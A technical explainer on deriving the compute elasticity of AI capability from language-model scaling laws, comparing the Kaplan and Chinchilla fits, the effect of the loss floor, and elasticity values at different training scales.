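# Deriving the compute elasticity of AI capability from scaling-law exponents

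## What the compute elasticity of capability is and what it is used for

The compute elasticity of capability is the percentage by which an AI model's capability rises when training computation increases by one percent and nothing else changes. Researchers use it to work out how much of AI's progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and to ask what would happen to progress if training runs stopped growing. The best-measured relation of this kind is a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. Because prediction error is different from capability, deriving the elasticity from a scaling law takes several conversions, each involving a choice that can change the result.

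### Compute, loss and the power law

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the function, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb, still in use, that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four more. Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens therefore takes roughly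 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Loss, L, measures a model's error in predicting text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a test text, in nats per token, and lower is better. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss, called the irreducible loss, E, would remain however large the model grew. The reducible loss, L − E, is the part that more compute can still remove.

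Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a power law in compute, provided that they divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C₀ is a constant and α is the exponent, for which published fits give different values. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. The formula puts no floor on loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line had to flatten before loss reached zero, but saw no sign of this in their data.

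### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs grows by one percent and the other inputs stay as they are. In symbols, for capability Y and compute C:

ε = (dY / Y) ÷ (dC / C) = d log Y / d log C

For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent. Suppose, for example, that Y = C^0.5. One percent more compute then raises Y by almost exactly half a percent, whatever the model's size. Multiplying the percentage change in compute by the elasticity is accurate only for small changes. Doubling C in this example raises Y by 41 percent, not 50. Training compute often grows several-fold between one model and the next, so the calculation must be done in logarithms.

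Few relations in AI follow a pure power law over their whole range. Where the curve bends on logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the local slope, so a value means little without the amount of compute at which it applies.

### Growth accounting with one input

The practice of splitting growth into inputs and a remainder comes from economics. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces its modern form to Robert Solow, who in 1957 started from a function that turns capital and labour into output and differentiated it. Output growth came out as the growth of each input multiplied by that input's elasticity, plus a term for the shift of the whole function. More machines and workers move an economy along the function. New technology shifts it. With training compute as the only measured input, the AI version is one line:

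growth of Y = ε × growth of C + residual

Growth here means the change in the natural logarithm over a period. Suppose the elasticity is the illustrative 0.5, and compute quadruples while capability triples. Compute alone would have doubled capability (4^0.5 = 2), so the residual is the remaining factor of 1.5. In logarithms, capability growth of 1.10 is the sum of 0.69 from compute and 0.41 from the residual. If the true elasticity were 0.25, the same data would imply that compute contributed a factor of only 1.41 and that the residual was 2.12. Any error in the elasticity therefore produces an error of the opposite sign in the residual.

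The residual includes measurement error, omitted inputs and the effects of a badly specified model, although people routinely read it as "algorithmic progress". Hulten therefore repeats an older economist's description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". For AI, these other factors would include better training data, wrong guesses about the compute used to train models whose developers do not disclose it, and models that have improved more on benchmarks than on anything else.

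Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied the method to human work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen randomly assigned language models. Merali first regressed task time on the model's release date to estimate the total yearly improvement. Merali then regressed task time on the model's training compute and multiplied the slope by the yearly growth of compute to estimate the contribution of scale. Subtracting this contribution from the total left what Merali calls "the Solow residual of AI production".

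Besides accounting for past progress, the compute elasticity is used to study whether AI could speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI research as a graph with arrows from inputs to outputs and an elasticity on each arrow. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of the elasticities around it. One of these, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is hard to observe, so Cunningham and colleagues set it equal to the response of capability to training compute. This is valid if a better algorithm acts exactly like extra compute, so that capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, usually called effective compute. They acknowledge evidence against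 this assumption. The compute elasticity also enters directly when they let revenue from AI pay for larger training runs.

### Why scaling laws have to supply the number

Economists usually infer an input's elasticity from its share of total cost, because the two are equal in competitive markets with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics weights capital and labour this way in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook. This method does not work for training compute and capability. Capability has no market price and no natural unit, so there is no basis for assuming constant returns. A cost share, which can never exceed one, also cannot match an elasticity whose size depends on the unit chosen for capability.

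That leaves experiments and observations on models of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues write that the elasticity of capability to training compute is precisely what scaling-law studies estimate. This is a little too quick. It holds for studies that relate compute to some measure of capability, but the classic scaling laws, and the most carefully controlled ones, relate compute to loss. A second link has to join loss to capability, and the chain rule of calculus shows how the two combine:

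elasticity of Y to C = (elasticity of Y to L) × (elasticity of L to C)

Both factors on the right are negative, since more compute lowers loss and lower loss raises capability, so their product is positive. If one percent more compute cut loss by 0.1 percent, and a one percent cut in loss raised capability by 5 percent, the elasticity would be 0.5, as in the earlier example. Because the factors multiply, overestimating either one by a third makes the result a third too high, even if the other is exact. The factor linking loss to capability is much less certain than the one linking compute to loss. Merali, writing five years after Kaplan and colleagues, still treated the step from lower loss to useful work as an open question.

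The formula also assumes that compute affects capability only through loss. Developers now also spend training compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. This can raise capability without lowering the loss on ordinary text. To include this effect, the formula would need a second path from compute to capability, with that path's product added to the first.

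In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Fit a scaling law to training runs that share a recipe (the architecture, data and methods) and differ in compute, and read off the exponent.
2. Convert the exponent into an elasticity of loss. Where the fitted law includes a floor, the exponent describes only the reducible loss, so the conversion depends on how near the model already is to that floor.
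3. Map loss to scores on tasks and benchmarks, which rarely move in proportion to it.
4. Choose the units of capability, such as percent correct, points on an index, or the length of task that a model can finish.
5. Compare the result with models that companies have actually released.
6. Multiply by the growth of compute, and subtract the product from the growth of capability to get the residual.

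### Elasticity and gain per tenfold compute

Many studies report the gain per tenfold compute, which is the absolute rise in a score or index when training compute increases by a factor of ten. This is easy to confuse with an elasticity, but one can stay constant while the other changes. In the example Y = C^0.5, the elasticity is constant, but raising compute from 1 to 10 adds 2.2 units of capability and raising it from 10 to 100 adds 6.8. If a benchmark score instead rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute, its elasticity falls, because the same number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher score.

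Percentage changes are not meaningful for some measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model fits the data equally well if one adds a constant to every capability and benchmark difficulty, or stretches the whole scale, so the paper sets zero by convention at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. The size of a one percent rise therefore depends on where zero is, as it does for temperature in Celsius. The gain in points per tenfold increase in compute does not depend on the zero, but it does change if the scale is stretched. Cunningham and colleagues derive an elasticity from the index by defining capability as e raised to the power of the index, so that each extra point multiplies capability by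 the same factor. The elasticity is then the gain in index points per tenfold increase in compute divided by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

Merali's figures are percentage changes in the time a task takes per tenfold increase in compute. The paper calls them elasticities, but they must be converted to logarithms and then divided by the same 2.3 to be elasticities in the sense used here.

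### Partial and historical slopes

The compute elasticity of capability assumes everything else stays fixed, but in the history of AI very little else has. Anson Ho explains the problem in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, using a graph of capability against training compute. With a single training recipe, models trained with more compute sit higher on the same line. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, because the same capability takes less compute. Released models sit on different lines, and the newer ones mostly have both more compute and better recipes, so a line drawn through all of them is steeper than the line for any single recipe.

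In the earlier figures, compute quadrupled and capability tripled, so the historical slope is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79. The partial elasticity, with the recipe fixed, was 0.5. The rest came from the new recipe, which raised capability as much as multiplying compute by a further 2.25 would have (the square root of 4 × 2.25 is 3). Using 0.79 in the growth accounts would credit the recipe's whole contribution to compute, so an analyst would find a residual of zero and conclude that better methods had contributed nothing.

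A forecaster who expects recipes to keep improving in step with compute, as they did in the past, can extrapolate the historical slope. The partial slope is the right one for growth accounting and for asking what happens when compute growth slows but research does not. However, the partial slope is hard to estimate from data on released models. An analyst can add a time trend to the regression as a proxy for better recipes, but Ho and colleagues warn that compute and algorithms improved together, so there is little independent variation to separate their effects.

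Merali's decomposition has this problem. To estimate the compute term, Merali uses training compute in the regression instead of release date, without controlling for date. Merali interprets the slope as the effect of scale alone, but the thirteen models also differed in age and recipe, so it is closer to a historical slope. If the models with more compute also tended to have better recipes, the method overstates compute's contribution and leaves too small a residual. Merali acknowledges that the slope is also imprecise.

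Training runs that vary compute and keep the recipe fixed avoid the confusion, which is the main reason to start from scaling laws rather than a chart of released models. But a new recipe may change the slope of the line as well as its position. Ho raises this possibility in the Epoch AI essay and cites experiments in which a newer architecture gained more from each increase in compute than an older one did. If so, the partial elasticity differs between recipes, and anyone doing growth accounting has to state which recipe's line they use.

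## Getting the loss exponent from Kaplan-style and Chinchilla-style fits

Published exponents for loss against training compute range from 0.050 to about 0.18, mostly because the low ones describe the whole loss and the high ones describe only the reducible loss. The rest of the gap comes from how researchers counted compute, how well they tuned their small models and how carefully they fitted the curve. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times more compute cuts the whole loss by 11 percent. With an exponent of 0.18, it cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent.

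### The two exponents of Kaplan and colleagues

Kaplan and colleagues published two values for the exponent α in their power law, L = (C₀ / C)^α. A direct fit to their training runs gives 0.057. Correcting for wasted compute gives 0.050, which they recommend for predictions.

The waste came from the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update. Bigger batches make each update more accurate, but beyond a critical batch size the compute spent on extra text is largely wasted. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens for most runs, whatever the size of the model. They estimated that the critical size rises as loss falls, roughly as 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.76 tokens. This is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats, just over half their batch size, and about 2.5 million at a loss of 2.5 nats, well above it.

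To correct for this, they estimated the compute that each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

Here B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. The formula divides compute by about 2.9 at a loss of 4, but only by about 1.2 at a loss of 2.5. This moves weak models further left on the graph than strong ones, so the same fall in loss covers a wider range of compute and the line becomes flatter. For these two points, the correction alone lowers the slope from 0.057 to about 0.051, which accounts for nearly all of the change.

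For growth accounting, 0.050 is a better choice than the uncorrected 0.057, even though growth accounting uses the compute that developers actually spend. Part of the 0.057 reflects how Kaplan and colleagues' fixed batches became less wasteful as their models improved. A developer who chooses a sensible batch size at every scale doesn't get that gain.

Neither fit has an irreducible loss term, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated roughly where this omission must make the fits break down. By their estimates, efficient training needs only slowly growing amounts of text as compute rises, but their separate law for loss against dataset size limits how low the loss can go with so little text. The two laws contradict each other at just under 10²⁴ FLOP, where the predicted loss is about 1.7 nats. They considered that point uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction and suggested that the loss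 there might roughly estimate the irreducible loss.

### The Chinchilla law and its frontier

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

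N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. From here on, α and β are the exponents on model size and data, and B is a fitted constant, not a batch size. The term A / N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it would remain even if training were perfect. The term B / D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

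Compute does not appear in the equation. It enters through the rule of thumb from the previous section, C = 6ND, which forces a choice: for a given budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The frontier exponent comes from making that choice as well as possible. Replacing D with C / (6N) leaves loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N / C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

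αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The left side is proportional to the improvement from one percent more parameters, and the right side to the improvement from one percent more text. Both cost the same compute, so if they differed, a developer could lower the loss by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G·(C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1 / G)·(C / 6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). Raising N_opt to the power −α produces compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). Raising D_opt to the power −β produces exactly the same power. The two penalties therefore shrink at the same rate along the frontier, and their sum is a single power law:

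L − E = K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

The constant is K = 6^γ·(A·G^(−α) + B·G^β). Hoffmann and colleagues give the formulas for N_opt and D_opt but do not state γ. Pearce and Song (2024) state it in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

The frontier exponent is always smaller than both α and β, because any increase in compute is split between a larger model and more training text. If α and β are equal, the frontier exponent is half of either. Using α itself, about 0.34, in an elasticity calculation would therefore roughly double the answer.

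Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, whatever that ratio is, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the two penalties fall with exponents α/2 and β/2. When α and β are close to each other, both exponents are close to γ, so training off the compute-optimal frontier raises K but hardly changes the slope.

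### Checking the constants

Putting Hoffmann and colleagues' printed exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, into the formula gives γ = 0.154. However, their fit has known errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate it without the original data. They reconstructed 245 runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss, to within about 0.01 nats, from the point's colour. They excluded five outliers that had trained on very little text for their size and refitted the equation to the other 240.

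| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| γ (calculated) | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in the source file of their paper. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens, but lowers γ only from 0.155 to 0.154.

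The larger error was in the optimisation. To find the best constants, Hoffmann and colleagues used a program that adjusts them step by step until the fit stops improving. They averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the measured improvements so small that the program stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The same error explains their implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of optimal model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

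A separate check also supports the refitted constants. At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute budget for Chinchilla, the replication's formula for N_opt gives 72 billion parameters and about 1.3 trillion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' own fitted equation gives only 40 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, a design they based mainly on two other methods of estimating the optimum.

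With the replication's constants, the frontier is approximately

L = 1.817 + 2710·C^(−0.1783)

The standard errors of α and β are both about 0.02. The standard error of γ would be about 0.007 if the errors in α and β were independent, and about 0.010 if they moved together, as they would if both resulted from an error in E. The constants A and B are much less certain, and B's standard error is more than half its value. But the data constrain the combination of all five constants far better than they constrain A or B alone.

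### Why the two laws disagree

Most of the debate about these laws concerned a different exponent, which governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.50. The explanations for this gap matter here because the experimental choices behind it also shift the loss curve.

The largest correction concerns which parameters are counted. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their counts of parameters and compute. They can be most of the total in a small model, though they are a minor part of it in a large one. Embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about ten million, according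 to the formula Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models.

Pearce and Song confirmed the effect by training five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got a model-size exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the disagreement with more than 900 training runs. They began by imitating Kaplan and colleagues' set-up with 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then removed one suspected fault after another. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the model-size exponent changed as follows:

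| Set-up | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' figure already included their batch-size correction. Before it, their exponent was 0.88.

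During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Their smallest models had often trained on the best number of tokens for their compute budget before warmup ended. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. In the final stage of the experiment, they chose the batch size, the learning rate and an optimiser smoothing setting separately for each model size.

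They also tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Adding a matched decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the tuned models reached 0.497 with no decay. This is strong evidence against decay as the main cause.

The effect on the loss exponent is less obvious because the faults push it in opposite directions. Leaving out the last layer understates the compute of small models most, which stretches the curve to the left and makes it flatter. A long warmup and poor tuning harm small models most, each raising their loss by up to half a nat, which makes the curve steeper. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, these effects nearly cancelled. Correcting all the faults changed the model-size exponent from 0.84 to 0.50 but barely moved the loss curve.

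This leaves the irreducible term and the range of scales as the main reasons why one tradition finds 0.05 and the other more than 0.15. To test this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial losses for 20 models as small as those of Kaplan and colleagues. They excluded embeddings from the compute count and fitted a power law with no irreducible term. The fitted exponent was 0.069 with the replication's constants and 0.066 with the original ones.

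Applying Kaplan and colleagues' method to data that follow the Chinchilla law with γ = 0.178 therefore gives an exponent of about 0.07. Pearce and Song list several other differences that could explain the small remaining gap to the uncorrected fit's 0.057, including the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training schedule.

### Fits with and without a floor

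No fixed factor converts an exponent fitted without E into one fitted with E, because the exponent without E depends on the range of compute. The table below uses the replication's frontier formula to show this for three ranges, each spanning a factor of 10,000. For each range, it gives the slope of the straight line through the two ends on logarithmic axes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss at the two ends | Exponent without E | Exponent with E = 1.817 |
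|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 4.34 and 2.31 | 0.069 | 0.178 |
| 10¹⁹ to 10²³ | 2.93 and 2.03 | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | 2.31 and 1.91 | 0.020 | 0.178 |

All three rows describe one curve. As compute grows, the reducible loss becomes a smaller share of the total, so reducing it by the same percentage lowers the total loss by a smaller percentage. A line fitted to small models therefore predicts too much improvement for large ones. The line may still fit very well over a short range of small models, which is probably why Kaplan and colleagues saw no need for a floor.

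Taking E from outside the data causes a different problem, because the exponent then depends on the value chosen. Suppose an analyst knows only the losses at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, 4.34 and 2.93, and has to guess E. Guesses of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 give exponents of 0.157, 0.188 and 0.234. This problem is worst for small experiments, because their losses are far above E and contain little information about its value.

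*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an irreducible loss of 1.9 and then fits power laws to frontier points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, with transformer models (the standard architecture for language models) of at most 29 million parameters. The paper compares transformers with an older architecture, and subtracting the same irreducible loss for both is a reasonable way to do this. The absolute size of either exponent still depends on the value of 1.9.

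Estimating E from the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, is better but leaves a milder form of the same weakness. A curve with a higher floor and a steeper descent can look almost the same as one with a lower floor and a gentler descent. At 10²¹ FLOP, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 2.30 and the replication's give 2.31, although the replication's exponent is 15 percent larger. The curves separate only beyond the data, and at 10²⁵ FLOP they are about 0.07 nats apart. An analyst therefore has to take γ and E from the same fit, because combining the exponent from one study with the floor from another gives a curve that neither study fitted to data.

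The floor, E, also depends on the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary puts more text into each token, so each token is harder to predict and the loss in nats per token is higher. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to multiply the loss by a constant. In the Chinchilla law, this would multiply E, A and B by that constant and leave α, β and γ unchanged, so the exponent may carry over between tokenizers even though E does not.

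### Published exponents side by side

The exponents in this table describe the whole loss where the floor is "none" and the reducible loss elsewhere.

| Fit | Exponent | Floor (E) | Text and vocabulary size | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, fixed batch size | 0.057 | none | WebText2, 50,257 | up to 1.5 billion, without embeddings |
| Kaplan and colleagues, corrected | 0.050 | none | WebText2, 50,257 | up to 1.5 billion, without embeddings |
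| Pearce and Song, artificial data | 0.066 to 0.069 | none | generated from the Chinchilla law | up to 1.58 billion, without embeddings |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 1.69, fitted | MassiveText, 32,000 | 70 million to 16 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 1.82, fitted | 240 of the runs by Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 million to 16 billion |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned | about 0.1 | fitted | RefinedWeb, 50,432 | 5 million to 901 million |

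The exponent that Porian and colleagues report is little more than half the 0.178 found in the Chinchilla replication. This is a substantial disagreement between two careful studies that used the same kind of curve, which includes a loss floor. Porian and colleagues describe their exponent as twice that of Kaplan and colleagues, but that ratio has no clear meaning because the Kaplan fit has no floor.

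The learning rate schedule may explain part of the difference. The runs behind the exponent of 0.1 kept the learning rate constant after warmup, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues let it decay. Porian and colleagues found that decay reduces loss by more as compute grows, and seems to make the loss fall faster. The constant rate hardly affected the best model size, which they were studying, but it probably lowered the loss exponent. Their main runs also used different text and stopped at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the loss floor is hard to locate. Nobody has separated these causes by experiment, so it would be wrong to average 0.1 and 0.178 as if they were two measurements of the same constant.

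For a standard transformer with a decaying learning rate, the replication's values of E = 1.817 and γ = 0.178 are the best starting point in the table. They cover the largest models, come with standard errors and agree with the design of a model that performed well. But they describe a training recipe from 2022, and a different architecture or better data could change either number.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

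The early stop in Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser went unnoticed for two years, although the paper is one of the most influential in the field. Readers found it only because they could recover the data from a graph in the paper. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 used a power law to describe their trends, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Li and colleagues' own analysis also shows that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each change a study's conclusions.

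The rule for measuring errors also affects the result. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of points far from the curve. When they raised the threshold beyond which this limit applies, the curve followed the small training runs too closely and predicted large ones poorly. At the threshold they chose, the fit treats many of the small runs as outliers, which suits a forecast for large models but shows that one equation did not describe all their data equally well. They also found that the frontier bends on logarithmic axes, so lines through its early, middle and late parts give different projections.

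A close fit to existing data is weak evidence that an equation will hold for larger models. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla equation to the full grid of training runs in a collection called Farseer and reports an R² of 0.995, meaning that the equation accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss. Yet its error on the most distant extrapolations is about three times its error inside the fitted range. When the equation is fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, R² falls to 0.954 and the error on the most distant extrapolations is four times as large as with the full grid.

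The paper's alternative lets model size and data interact, as a formula by Kaplan and colleagues did, whereas the Chinchilla law adds a separate penalty for each. When both are fitted to the L-shaped data, the alternative has a much lower error on distant predictions, 1.57 against 9.82 in the paper's units. When they are fitted to the full grid, the advantage almost disappears, at 2.32 against 2.46. The evidence for the interaction is therefore good where data are sparse, but weak for distant predictions from a full grid. If the interaction is real, it also affects the derivation above, because γ = αβ/(α+β) follows from adding two separate penalties. A different equation would require repeating the minimisation, and the resulting exponent might vary with compute.

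Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when several different models explain the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to the estimation of scaling laws. The two sets of Chinchilla constants are a simple example, since they give nearly the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP. The choice between them hardly matters for predicting the loss at a scale inside the data. But an elasticity depends on the slope, which is more sensitive to the choice, and applying the elasticity to larger models also depends on the floor.

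The best remedy is to predict the loss of a run that was not used in the fit. Porian and colleagues did this with a 901-million-parameter model trained with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in their main experiments. Its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend. The same kind of curve extrapolated poorly in their experiments with untuned models, which suggests that poor tuning at small scale can distort the exponent even when the equation is suitable. A threefold increase in compute is still a modest extrapolation, because leading models are trained with many thousands of times more.

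### What a usable fit has to state

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for authors of scaling studies in general. For someone who wants to derive an elasticity, the necessary items are fewer:

- The full equation, with its constants to at least four significant figures. The damage from rounding β shows why two are not enough.
- Whether the exponent applies to the whole loss or to the reducible loss. In the second case the study also has to give E and say whether it was an estimate from the data or an assumption.
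- What counts as compute, in particular whether the total includes embeddings and the last layer. The choice matters little for models with billions of parameters and a great deal for those with a few million.
- The text and the tokenizer, without which a value of E has no meaning.
- The range of compute, and how the researchers divided each budget between model size and text.
- The learning-rate schedule, the length of warmup, and which settings the researchers tuned at each model size.
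- The joint uncertainty of the constants. Separate error bars for E, α and β conceal that their errors tend to move together, so a file with the loss of every run is more useful than any of them.
- The result of at least one prediction for a run larger than those in the fit.

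## Turning the exponent into an elasticity of loss at a given scale

The elasticity of loss shrinks as compute grows, even when the frontier exponent is constant. In the Chinchilla replication, one percent more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 0.178 percent at every scale. It cuts the total loss by 0.038 percent at 10²¹ FLOP but by only 0.009 percent at 10²⁵, because the reducible part is then a smaller share of the total.

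### The formula

On the compute-optimal frontier, L = E + K·C^(−γ). Differentiating with respect to the logarithm of compute gives the slope of the loss curve:

dL / d log C = −γ·K·C^(−γ) = −γ(L − E)

Dividing by L turns the slope into an elasticity:

elasticity of L to C = −γ(L − E) / L

The elasticity of total loss is therefore the exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. At 10²¹ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a loss of 2.306 nats, of which 0.489 is reducible, so the elasticity is −0.178 × 0.489 / 2.306, or −0.038. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the loss is 1.912 nats, of which 0.095 is reducible, and the elasticity is −0.009.

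Kaplan et al.'s law has no floor on loss, so its elasticity is −0.050 at every scale. The replication's elasticity matches this at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and is closer to zero above that point. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, Kaplan et al.'s law predicts a 37 percent fall in loss, while the replication predicts 17 percent. Holding the replication's elasticity constant at its 10²¹ FLOP value would give a 29 percent fall over the same range, which is still far too large.

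The superelasticity is the percent change in an elasticity per one percent of extra input. For total loss it is −γE / L, which is −0.14 at 10²¹ FLOP and approaches −γ as the loss nears its floor.

### Total loss, reducible loss or perplexity

Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Since the natural log of perplexity is the loss, the elasticity of perplexity is the slope of loss against log compute, −γ(L − E). The table gives all three elasticities, calculated from the replication's frontier. The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the runs used for the fit.

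| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats per token) | Reducible share | Elasticity of total loss | Elasticity of reducible loss | Elasticity of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4.34 | 58% | −0.104 | −0.178 | −0.450 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 38% | −0.068 | −0.178 | −0.198 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 21% | −0.038 | −0.178 | −0.087 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 11% | −0.019 | −0.178 | −0.038 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 5% | −0.009 | −0.178 | −0.017 |

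Anyone with the model and a test text can measure total loss. Its elasticity is also the same in nats per token as in bits per byte, because converting between them only multiplies the loss by a constant. But a one percent fall in total loss removes a fifth of the reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP and less than a fiftieth at 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Reducible loss is the natural choice for a single elasticity that holds at every scale, but a constant elasticity does not mean steady progress. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, points out that the compute needed to reach a target loss L grows as (L − E)^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times more compute. The next halving takes 49 times more again and removes only half as many nats. Reducible loss also has the drawback that it cannot be observed without first estimating E.

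Perplexity avoids that problem, at least locally, because two training runs of slightly different size give the slope of the loss curve without an estimate of the loss floor. But the elasticity of perplexity depends on the unit of text. If a token averages four bytes, the elasticity of per-byte perplexity is a quarter of that of per-token perplexity.

The choice between total and reducible loss does not affect the elasticity of capability to compute, provided that the elasticity of capability to loss uses the same measure. Suppose that at 10²¹ FLOP a 1 percent cut in reducible loss raised capability by 2 percent. The elasticity of capability to compute would be 2 × 0.178, or 0.36. Multiplying the 2 by the elasticity of total loss instead would give 0.076, which is too low by a factor of nearly five. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same mistake would make the result too low by a factor of 20.

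### What an uncertain floor does

In the replication, E has a standard error of 0.03 nats. This has little effect at 10²¹ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ it is almost a third of the reducible loss. With total loss and γ held fixed, moving E by one standard error in either direction gives an elasticity between −0.035 and −0.040 at 10²¹ FLOP, and between −0.006 and −0.012 at 10²⁵.

This slightly exaggerates the problem because a higher floor usually comes with a steeper exponent, so comparing complete fits is fairer. The unrounded constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give elasticities of −0.041 at 10²¹ FLOP and −0.012 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which differ from the replication's by 7 percent and nearly 40 percent respectively.

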